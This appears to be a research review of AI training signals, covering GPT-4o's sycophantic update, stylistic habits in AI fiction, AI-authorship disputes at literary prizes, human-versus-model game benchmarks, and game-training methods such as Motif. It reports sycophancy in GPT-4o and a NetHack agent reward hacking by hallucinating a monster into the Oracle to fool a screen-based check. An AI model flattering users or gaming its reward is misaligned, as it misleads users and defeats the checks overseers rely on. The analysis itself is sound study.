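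OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

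The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they measured nearly the same thing. They used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please users in the moment would do well on them. The Meta and Yale researchers had a similar problem when their training judge and the gold standard shared the same weaknesses. OpenAI's testers could notice other things because they spent a long time with the model and were looking for faults.

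This is some evidence for trusting experts over logged feedback, but it is one case, and OpenAI wrote about it because the testers turned out to be right. A company has little reason to publish an account of a launch where its testers' worries proved unfounded. OpenAI's account also doesn't compare the update with the same update minus the thumbs data, so we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

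OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, as posted on its forum). The original post adds that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that no single default personality could suit them all. Better data about the average user would not solve that problem.

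OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It began adding tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. It still considers thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Similar ratings of fiction might reliably identify the stories that annoyed people, even if they can't be used to separate good stories from merely agreeable ones.

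### Eyeball kicks

People outside the companies can't see these logs, but they can read the fiction that released models write. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist analyzed stories by DeepSeek-R1 and by an experimental model that OpenAI trained specifically for fiction. Scott Alexander discussed the analysis in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Nostalgebraist's main idea is the "eyeball kick", a term from the poet Allen Ginsberg, used here for a flashy phrase that impresses the reader immediately. In one example, the AI narrator introduces "absence and latency like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". The phrase joins something abstract to something concrete, a habit that nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, found in several models. They also noticed that the same few images recurred, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats, along with many sentences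 that reject one description in favour of another. When asked for a different story, R1 tended to write one with the same features.

Any reader can check these observations against the stories. The habits are also unlikely to be one developer's accident, since models from different companies share them. But a critic's examples can show only that a habit exists, not how common it is or how often human writers do the same thing.

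Alexander suggests a cause. He thinks both models were "likely trained through RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), with ratings from people who had little training. A model of limited ability under strong pressure to please such raters would learn a few simple tricks, producing text that sounds literary for the half-second before the reader realises it means little. Klinge and colleagues' argument about kitsch leads to much the same prediction.

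Alexander compares this to an essay by a Kenyan writer who objected to being told that he sounds like ChatGPT. The writer says that pupils preparing for a national exam had 40 minutes to impress a marker, so they learned to open with a proverb and to use lists of "wow words" in place of plain ones like "walked". Alexander attributes both cases to writers with a limited command of the language trying to impress markers who also had a limited command of it. The comparison makes his explanation more plausible because it suggests that hurried grading can produce ornate prose without any AI, but it doesn't show that hurried grading caused R1's prose style.

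That part remains a conjecture. R1's developers are best known for rewarding correct answers and working code, although they could also have used human preferences at another stage. A commenter on the blog justismills suggests instead that habits could spread by imitation, because nearly every model learns partly from text that ChatGPT wrote, or that OpenAI may have copied R1's published training recipe. An AI judge could also have taught the habit without human raters, since OpenAI's models rated Heilig's literary nonsense highly.

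Alexander may also blame the raters too much. A striking image can be a merit in a single story, and a rater who sees only a few stories, like the lay readers of the five-sentence stories, can't tell that the image is overused. Training would therefore encourage it in every story, even if each rating came from an excellent critic.

In *Mode collapse*, Gwern blames instruction tuning, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, for making outputs sound alike. He reports that models tuned this way may refuse to write unrhymed poetry, or quietly steer a poem towards rhyme. His claim is easier to test than Alexander's. Researchers could ask the same model for stories before and after each stage of training and count the eyeball kicks. If these became common only after training on quick ratings, Alexander's explanation would look much stronger.

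### StoryScope

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) provide counts, which a critic's reading lacks, though they count choices about plot and narration more than phrases. They took 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies and had Gemini 2.5 Flash work out a writing prompt from each one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from the same prompts, producing 51,336 AI stories after 24 refusals. The stories averaged about 4,750 words, which is long enough for their structure to be worth measuring.

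To decide what to measure, the researchers had GPT-5.1 summarise 600 of the stories in a fixed format, compare the versions written for each prompt, and propose questions that would tell them apart, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. After merging duplicates, they had 304 questions, which they call features. Gemini 3 Flash then answered all of them for every story. In a sample of 240, its answers agreed well with people's, with an average kappa of 0.84.

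| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explicitly explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations and metaphors | 38% | 81% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |
| Addresses the reader directly | 28% | 7% |

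A program given only the answers to 257 questions about narrative, and none about style, usually classified stories correctly as written by a person or a model. Its macro-F1 score, which averages how well it identifies each of the two classes, was 93.2%. Labeling every story as AI-written would be right for five stories out of six but would score only about 45%. A program given the text itself scored 99.9%, so the narrative features are useful mainly because people can understand them.

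The researchers also had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, needless explanation and overblown prose. The program's score on these fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 93.9%, so removing eyeball kicks wouldn't make a story's structure look human. Training on expert edits, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, may have the same limit, because a writer who repairs an AI paragraph leaves the plot as it was.

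These records are good evidence of patterns, because the same tendencies appear across thousands of prompts and five companies' models, and they are much too large to be due to chance.

However, StoryScope includes no reader ratings, so it can't show whether AI stories are worse where they differ from human ones. More flashbacks, for example, don't necessarily make a story better. Russell and colleagues treat rarity as a stand-in for originality, and measure it by a story's distance from its 25 nearest neighbours in the collection. By this measure, the human story was the rarest of the six versions for 57.8% of prompts. But five-sixths of the collection is AI-written, so an AI story has many more potential neighbours than a human one. A fairer comparison is how widely each author group's stories spread around their own average. By that measure, the human stories were about a fifth more spread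 out than a typical model's. Thousands of different people probably wrote the human stories, so we should expect some extra variety.

The comparison also isn't quite even, because the human authors never saw the prompts. They wrote first, and Gemini then reduced each story to a premise. A model working from that premise may produce a tidy plot partly because the premise is tidy. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, left the human stories out for this reason and asked only how similar the five models' stories were to one another. His index compares the average distance between two models' stories written for the same prompt, D_same, with the distance between stories written for different but similar prompts, D_matched:

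(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

Across 213 narrative features, the index was 0.406, so stories for the same prompt were about 41% closer to each other than stories for different prompts. It fell to 0.250 when Sedaghat Payam kept only the 690 prompts that had a very similar counterpart, which suggests that differences between the prompts explain a good part of the first figure. The index also can't measure what the models do regardless of the prompt, as he acknowledges. If every model explained its theme in every story, that feature would add nothing to the distance between stories, whether or not they shared a prompt.

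Neither study can identify a cause, because a finished story reflects every stage of a model's training. The high rate of explained themes, for example, could come from a rubric, since a judge looking for a clear theme will find it most easily when the narrator states it. It could equally come from the models' training text, or from their usual job of explaining things to users. Each model also had its own habits. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources, and Claude's stories escalated less than those from any other source. These differences probably reflect decisions at each company, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

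### The Commonwealth and Caine prizes

Literary prizes also provide a public record of what expert panels admire. In 2026, accusations of AI use led to inquiries at two prizes.

The Free Press (2026) reports that readers and then five judges cut the 7,806 entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. According to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*, the judges called the language of one winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, "sublime". *Granta* published the winners in May, and some readers soon said that Nazir's sentences sounded like a chatbot's. The detector Pangram classified his story and one by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta as entirely AI-written, and one by Sharon Aruparayil of India as partly AI-written.

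The writers denied using AI. Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) records that everyone on the shortlist had personally stated that they used no AI. The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026) reports that Nazir said a chronic health condition makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates to his phone and then edits lightly. Aruparayil told the newspaper that the claim about her story was false.

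The foundation interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied that they had not used AI, and Nazir later won the overall prize. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026) reports that *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, had asked Claude about Nazir's story, and Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence about authorship. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Rausing had said in May that "perhaps we never will know". The foundation has since delayed the opening of the next competition to January 2027 while it reviews its rules, according to The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026).

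In October, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for "The Blue Fighter". Days later, Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-written, except for a quotation from another author's poem. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Kundizeza told the press the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. The Caine Prize had an independent forensic investigator analyse his drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of work. The review found no evidence of AI use, and on 11 November the trustees confirmed the award and declared the matter closed.

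The best argument for taking Pangram's results seriously is its reported record on older stories. A scientist at the company said that no winning Commonwealth stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written, Scroll reports. Vara told the BBC that every earlier Caine winner she had tested came out as "100% human", according to iAfrica's *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Winner of AI Allegations After Forensic Review* (2026). If Pangram simply mistook Caribbean or African English for AI writing, it should have flagged some of those stories too. But good results on older fiction don't establish how often it is wrong about new fiction, especially if people have begun to pick up habits from the AI text they read. Drafts are more direct evidence than style, because they record how someone wrote the story. Both inquiries examined drafts and cleared the writers. Each prize had an interest in the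 outcome, but nobody has published comparable evidence against the inquiries' findings.

On those findings, neither panel gave a prize to a machine, so the disputes don't show that AI fooled expert judges. They also don't show that the judges had poor taste, because Pangram estimates who wrote a text, not how good it is, and many of the people who mocked Nazir's prose online already knew about the accusation. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that Doughty stood by the story after the review, calling it original and "deeply moving". Even a panel that did honour an AI story might have judged the text well, since the trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment preferred some AI passages when they didn't know the source.

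A prize is also a weak standard, because the result may depend on who judges. At least seven people read each of the five Commonwealth winners, so those choices are well supported. But any of the 7,606 entries that missed the list of 200 may have failed because it was poor or because one early reader didn't like it. No second panel judged the same entries, so nobody knows how many of the five winners another panel would have chosen. The organisers could find out by giving the same 200 stories to two separate panels.

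The disputes may also change what panels reward. The Caine Prize will require declarations about AI use for 2027 and give judges guidance on raising concerns. Kundizeza says nearly all the major accusations of the past year were against writers who aren't white, which he calls "just another form of gatekeeping", according to Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation* (2026). Judges who fear embarrassment could avoid ornate or formal prose, including the kind that Kenyan schools taught. Their choices would then partly reflect which stories looked safe from accusation, and a model trained on those choices would learn to avoid sounding like AI, whether or not its writing improved.

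## Benchmark comparisons: games in which people still do better

Comparing models with people is easier in games than in story writing, because both can play the same game and a program can record the result. The comparison still depends on which people played, how long they had and what help the model received.

### How researchers make a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task as the AI, under stated conditions. To make one, a researcher recruits players, decides how much practice, time and instruction they get, and reduces their results to a single measure, such as the share of attempts that succeeded, the median score, or whether anyone succeeded.

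Suppose 30 people each try 70 games, and each person has a 20% chance of winning any one of them. The average player wins 14 games. The chance that all 30 people fail at a particular game is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800, so there is a 92% chance that every game has at least one winner. A researcher could then truthfully report that people beat all 70 games. A model that beat 50 would seem worse than people, although it won more than three times as many games as the average player. Such a report does show that the games are fair, because people won them without secret information, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person plays.

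Tests of first attempts also miss how well people improve with practice. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people and language models repeatedly play three simple games, including a small version of Othello. Beginners at Othello are tempted to flip as many discs as possible, which often leaves them with few good moves later. The researchers measured how often players chose a better move when the tempting one was a serious mistake. People shifted fairly steadily towards longer-range play, while systems designed to learn from their own past games improved erratically and often lost their gains.

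### Programs built for one game

Specialised programs beat champions at chess and Go years ago, but leading models still lose at a phone game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mastering one game from carrying skill over to another. AlphaGo combined search with self-play, and AlphaStar and OpenAI Five extended large-scale training to the real-time games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Each program learned from observations, controls and rewards specific to its game. DreamerV3, a later system, used the same training settings on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate policy for each one, so the learning method transferred between tasks but the skill did not.

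A general model such as GPT-6 Astra must rely on what it already knows when it plays a new game. The tests below cover models of this kind, and the models' failures don't show that a specialised program would also fail.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid, run by the ARC Prize foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. That is a low bar, since a game that only one person in five can complete would qualify about 62% of the time.

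The scores use a stricter baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public took part, and they were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If ten people tried a level and three finished it, in 40, 60 and 200 actions, the baseline would be 60, and the seven failures wouldn't count. A model's score depends on both completing levels and using few actions. A score near 100% therefore means that the model completes levels in about as few actions as a typical successful player, which is better than a typical player does.

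When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, after rescoring in April. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on another setup, the Provider Adapter.

The two setups differ in what the model retains between requests. On the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations to fit its context window. This affects the score more than reasoning effort does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score on the standard setup. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a task.) The 99.9% run also cost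 less than the 62.7% run, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's contribution. Keeping a train of thought gives the model no information about the puzzles, and human players do it without any special setting. The standard setup is still useful for comparing different companies' models on equal terms. The dispute began in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test had underrated GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the test series, replied by ruling out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

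Part of the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% to Astra's 99.9% therefore came from the change of setup. It is fairer to compare Opus 5's 30.16% with Astra's 62.7%, though ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, where Astra scored 54.8%. The gain is still very large for six weeks.

By November, other companies had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. These scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%, because the same list gives GPT-6 99.95%. Some models on the list had hardly begun to close the gap. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

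ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models, because a model might solve a puzzle only by trying far more. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

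### Hidden rules in DiG-bench

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as isolating abstract reasoning. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) disagree in *DiG-bench*, because players must also interpret a picture. Their 70 games use short strings of text instead. As in ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover both the rules and the goal, and many games include a sandbox for experiments. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, a player learns that a certain symbol builds a bridge, then meets a barrier too wide for it. By experimenting in the sandbox, the player discovers that standing on a different symbol makes the bridge three times as long.

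At least one person beat each of the 70 games at the first attempt. The players came from academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities, among other places, and some spent more than an hour on a single game. The researchers used their results only to confirm that people could beat the games, so the results don't show how well an average person would do. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the eight models that played the whole set, beat 50 games. Between them, the eight models beat 57. Because the human result of 70 is also pooled, it is better compared with 57 than with 50, but even that comparison is loose because most models tried each game only once.

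Together, the models beat 9 of the 20 hardest games. But Battleday and colleagues ranked the games by how hard they were for machines, so the low score on the hardest ones is partly a result of the ranking. In the other five tiers, the models beat 48 of 50 games. People had beaten 13 games that none of these models could, which is better evidence of a gap.

The researchers then tested whether the hidden rules caused the difficulty. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of how each game worked and how to win it, but no advice on strategy. It beat 69 games, up from 18 without the rules. In the remaining game it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using the sandbox, as one would expect once it knew the rules.

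This is strong evidence that Gemini could carry out a solution once it knew the rules. But because the description included the goal, the experiment can't separate discovering how a game works from discovering what counts as winning. The researchers also didn't repeat it with Opus 5, which may fail at the hardest games for other reasons.

When five of ARC-AGI-3's public games were translated into text to test how much the pictures matter, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level in about as many steps as people took. This suggests that much of the early gap between models and people on ARC-AGI-3 came from reading the grid. However, the translation wasn't the only change, because the basic DiG-bench harness also carries over a model's reasoning from one move to the next where the provider allows it.

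That feature may also explain why agent products didn't help. Prime Agent, which runs Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games but did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games. The runs ended on 11 August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they can't show whether the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3 would also beat the remaining 13 games.

### Strategy in a game that pauses

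*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested strategy instead of discovery, using Beyond All Reason, an open-source war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the areas near their side's units. The models received a description of the units and buildings. In full matches, the game ran for one minute at a time and paused while the model chose its orders, so slow replies did not put it at a disadvantage. The game's software handled details such as aiming and finding a path.

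People played through the same interface. The game's built-in computer players, set to one of three levels, filled all the other places, including those of allies. The table gives the share of matches won at the easiest and hardest levels, with the best result among eight models.

| Match | People, easiest | Best model, easiest | People, hardest | Best model, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
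| Two against two | 100% | 83% | 100% | 20% |
| Three against four | 100% | 17% | 80% | 0% |
| Four-way free-for-all | 100% | 20% | 70% | 0% |

A player exactly as good as the three built-in opponents would win about 25% of four-way matches, so 20% at the easiest level is only slightly worse than even. The human figures come from only ten matches per setting, compared with 30 for each model, but the difference between seven wins in ten and none in 30 is far too large to be luck. Ordinary software can also win these matches, since a model that lost one-against-one lost to a standard program that comes with the game.

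The result depended heavily on the software around the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash won 17% of its easiest one-against-one matches with an older agent system and all of them with the researchers' own. Their system lets a model command groups of units, give orders that depend on later events and keep a memory of the match. Kim and colleagues call the models they tested state-of-the-art, but they didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude.

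### League of Legends without a pause

In League of Legends, each player controls one character, called a champion, in a fast team battle. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) set 36 tasks in the real game, each with a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. One task was to bring a champion to level 6, learn its most powerful ability and raise its maximum health by at least 350 within nine minutes. The models saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. The game kept running while they decided what to do.

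Two people who had each played more than 200 matches completed all 36 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the best of three models, completed nine. Yu presents the human result as proof that experienced players can complete the tasks, not as an estimate for people in general, and a beginner might well fail many of them. But the tasks were modest by the game's standards, since 26 had no computer-controlled champions and the other ten had champions that played at beginner level. No model got a kill or an assist when a task required one.

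Delay seems to be part of the problem. At low reasoning effort, Astra took 7.5 seconds on average to respond and completed nine tasks. At high effort, it took 16.7 seconds and completed six. In one run at medium effort, its champion was fighting monsters when the game supplied a screenshot, and the model took 144.6 seconds to answer. By the time the model clicked, the champion had killed a monster and died, and an inactivity warning covered the spot it was aiming for.

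A fast reply wasn't enough, however. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash responded in 2.8 seconds at low effort but completed only two tasks, and in a recorded example it kept clicking in the wrong places. Astra completed nine tasks at one setting and six at another, but that difference could also be chance, because each setting had only one run per task. Yu acknowledges that the study doesn't isolate the effect of delay. Running the same model on the same tasks with the game paused would isolate it.

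### Two minutes with an unfamiliar game

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the human baseline closest to an ordinary person's performance. They used an AI model to build simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, with people correcting the results. They then recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten games for two minutes apiece, so about ten people played each game. Seven models played the same games, which paused every second so that the model could choose its next actions.

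For each game, the researchers calculated

100 × the model's score / the median human score

and raised any result below 1 to 1 (they also capped results at 10,000). They then took the geometric mean over the 100 games. The best model scored 8.5, where the median person scores 100.

The gap between the models and people is real, but its exact size depends on the formula. A geometric mean gives great weight to failures, so the score doesn't mean that the model played every game about a twelfth as well as people. A model that matched the median person in half the games and got nowhere in the rest would score √(100 × 1), or 10. The models in fact made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human median in most of the others. The lower limit of 1 is also arbitrary. If a model scored zero in 35 of the games, lowering the limit to 0.1 would reduce a result of 8.5 to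 about 3.8.

The models did about as badly in games that need little quick coordination, so slow reactions probably weren't the main cause. They did worst in games that human raters had marked as demanding in memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. Ying and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3. The 8.5 figure therefore describes models available in early 2026 and may be far too low for current ones.

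### Which difficulties the tests isolate

Hidden rules, continuous action and long plans account for many of the failures, but most of the tests combine at least two of them.

| Test | Human result | Best model's result | Hidden rules | Play continues while the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% (economy of a typical finisher) | 100% (GPT-6.2) | Yes | No |
| DiG-bench | 70 of 70 games (all players together) | 50 of 70 (Claude Opus 5) | Yes | No |
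| RTSGameBench, hardest free-for-all | 70% of matches | 0% | No | No |
| LOLPlay | 36 of 36 tasks | 9 of 36 (GPT-6 Astra) | No | Yes |
| AI GameStore | 100 (median player) | 8.5 | In part | No |

Only DiG-bench isolates one of these causes well, because the researchers gave the same model the same games with and without the rules. RTSGameBench supplies the rules and pauses the game, so neither missing rules nor time pressure can explain the human lead there. Difficulty planning far ahead is a plausible explanation. Kim and colleagues' agent won 43% of its games against medium-level opponents, but only 13% when it couldn't plan sequences of orders in advance and 20% without its memory. But the models did worst against several opponents, so predicting what other players will do may matter just as much. AI GameStore can show only that models fail more often in games with certain demands, and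 games that need a lot of planning often need memory as well.

Whether a game is "human-only" therefore depends on the date and the setup. ARC-AGI-3 was human-only in March 2026. By September that was no longer true for GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved, but in October it was still true for Muse Spark Open. LOLPlay's tasks are human-only for general models that play from screenshots, although OpenAI Five had learned to play Dota 2, a similar game, by 2019. A developer who picks a training game because AI plays it badly should first test the model they plan to train in the harness they plan to use, since a published score only a few months old may already be out of date.

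## Experiments on training signals in games

A program can learn to play a game well without learning from a better player. In 2017, the company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The program started with only the rules and learned by playing only against itself, making random moves at first. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had first trained on recorded games of strong human players.

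### Why self-play works for a beginner

A beginner that plays only masters learns nothing, because it loses every game whichever moves it tries. If it plays a copy of itself instead, it wins about half the time, however badly both sides play. Some of the moves in the games it wins will be slightly better than those in the games it loses, and training makes them more common. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay evenly matched and the results stay informative.

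AlphaGo Zero's training also provided feedback on individual moves, as well as on the result of the game. Before each move, a search explored possible continuations, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the actual winner of the game, as determined by the rules. The improved network made the next search stronger.

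Self-play needs a clear result that a program can determine and many games played quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while someone who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. A game with a clear winner may still be too slow for self-play if it runs only at normal speed and the researcher can't copy the software.

The opponents also have to expose the learner's weaknesses. If no opponent ever tries a certain attack, a program can become very strong without learning to defend against it.

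### How people beat strong Go programs

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, called an adversary, that was trained to beat it. The adversary's most successful method was the cyclic attack, in which it lets KataGo form a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack could succeed even when KataGo's search used ten million steps per move. The Go expert on the research team learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

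The rules gave the right result in every game KataGo played, so the reward wasn't at fault. But the copies of itself that it played against seldom attacked in this way, so it could learn about the weakness from very few of those results. The same kind of reward, a win or a loss, was enough to train the adversary to exploit the weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the cyclic attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo. The developer added positions from that attack too, and the researchers trained another adversary that beat the updated program by using a larger ring. This adversary won less often than the original attack had against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training helped but didn't remove the weakness. The researchers note that a person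 can easily play these positions correctly. Even in a game where AI is far stronger overall, people can handle some situations better, and self-play may not find those situations.

### Motif: rewards for a game with rare successes

In other games, a learner may never reach the event that earns a reward. NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and hundreds of kinds of monsters. One standard task gives an agent 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down, and nothing for anything else. An untrained agent dies long before it reaches the Oracle, so every attempt scores zero.

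Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to supply rewards along the way. Their method has three steps.

1. The language model compares events. NetHack displays a short message on 10–20% of screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from games played by an ordinary learning agent and formed 500,000 pairs. Meta's Llama 2 70B then described what it knew about NetHack, analysed the two messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither.
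2. A small reward model learns from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. It can then score a message almost instantly, so the language model doesn't have to read billions of screens.
3. A separate agent plays the game and learns by reinforcement from the reward model's scores, with or without the game's own reward.

The researchers also had to stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. If the reward model gives a message the score r, and the message has now appeared N times in the current game, the agent receives

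r / N³

The reward for a message is divided by N³, where N is the number of times it has appeared, so the second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Even if the message repeated forever, the total would be only about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, pursuing objects it could not use. Messages that score in the bottom half earn nothing, which removes some of the language model's less reliable judgments.

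An agent trained only on these rewards achieved a higher NetHack score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did even better. On tasks that give a reward only on the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, while Motif made substantial progress. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than a standard method that rewards novelty but ended with a lower success rate.

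Llama 2 made no progress when the researchers had it play NetHack directly, but an agent trained on its judgements played much better. This is strong evidence that a model can judge some parts of a game it plays badly. The judgements were fairly easy, however. Llama only had to recognise that killing a monster is usually better than bumping into a wall, while the agent learned how to kill one through practice. Llama's reasoning was also sometimes wrong. It correctly preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone", but the reason it gave was that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although the message described a staircase going up. The reward model also tended to favour longer messages, as AI judges of writing often do.

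Motif depends on what people have written about the game. Llama 2 could generate a detailed description of NetHack's goal and dangers, but an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described it as a first-person shooter and would have been a poor judge. The standard prompt also included instructions to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and descending stairs. Motif still worked without these hints, but less well. For a newly invented game with hidden rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, the judge would have no written advice to draw on.

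The rewards also changed how the agent played. NetHack gives points for descending and for collecting gold, so the score-trained agent rushed down and met monsters it was too weak to fight, while the Motif agent killed more monsters and lived longer. The player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. The score-trained agent killed it in 99.4% of games and the Motif agent in 33.4%, although that figure varied widely between training runs. Most human players would keep the pet, so the AI judge captured part of their idea of good play that the score omits.

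### Finding the Oracle by hallucinating

The agent trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded in about 30% of attempts at the Oracle task, where no earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, then kill it and eat its corpse. Eating the corpse makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as random other characters. The agent then stood peacefully beside a monster until the monster looked like the Oracle. The success check used only what appeared on the screen, so the agent received the 50 points.

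The mistake was in the outcome check, not the AI judge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms hadn't discovered the trick, possibly because Motif explored more deeply and reached rarer parts of the game. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that training can exploit a flaw only if the policy sometimes triggers it, since a policy that explores better triggers more flaws.

Klissarov and colleagues then changed the rule so that success counted only if the agent was sober. Motif still found the real Oracle in some games, but less often. The researchers also reworded the language model's prompt, keeping almost the same meaning. Under the original rule, the agent trained with the new prompt learned to go down the dungeon and find the Oracle properly, though nobody could have predicted from reading the two prompts which one would produce the trick.

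### Later versions of the method

One drawback of Motif is that its messages came from an agent already trained on the game's score for a billion steps, so it relied indirectly on a frequent signal even on tasks with rare rewards. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement. In its system, ONI, a language model labels messages while the agent is learning, and a reward model learns from the labels at the same time. The language model labelled about 810,000 messages during a run of two billion game steps, which took around 20 hours.

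ONI matched Motif on every task except the Oracle one, where apparent success may have been a hallucination. Labelling each message as helpful or unhelpful worked as well as comparing pairs of messages, and one version of the reward model performed about as well with only 1% of the labels. A small number of coarse labels can therefore be enough early in NetHack. Zheng and colleagues expect finer comparisons to matter more later in the game, where the messages are more varied.

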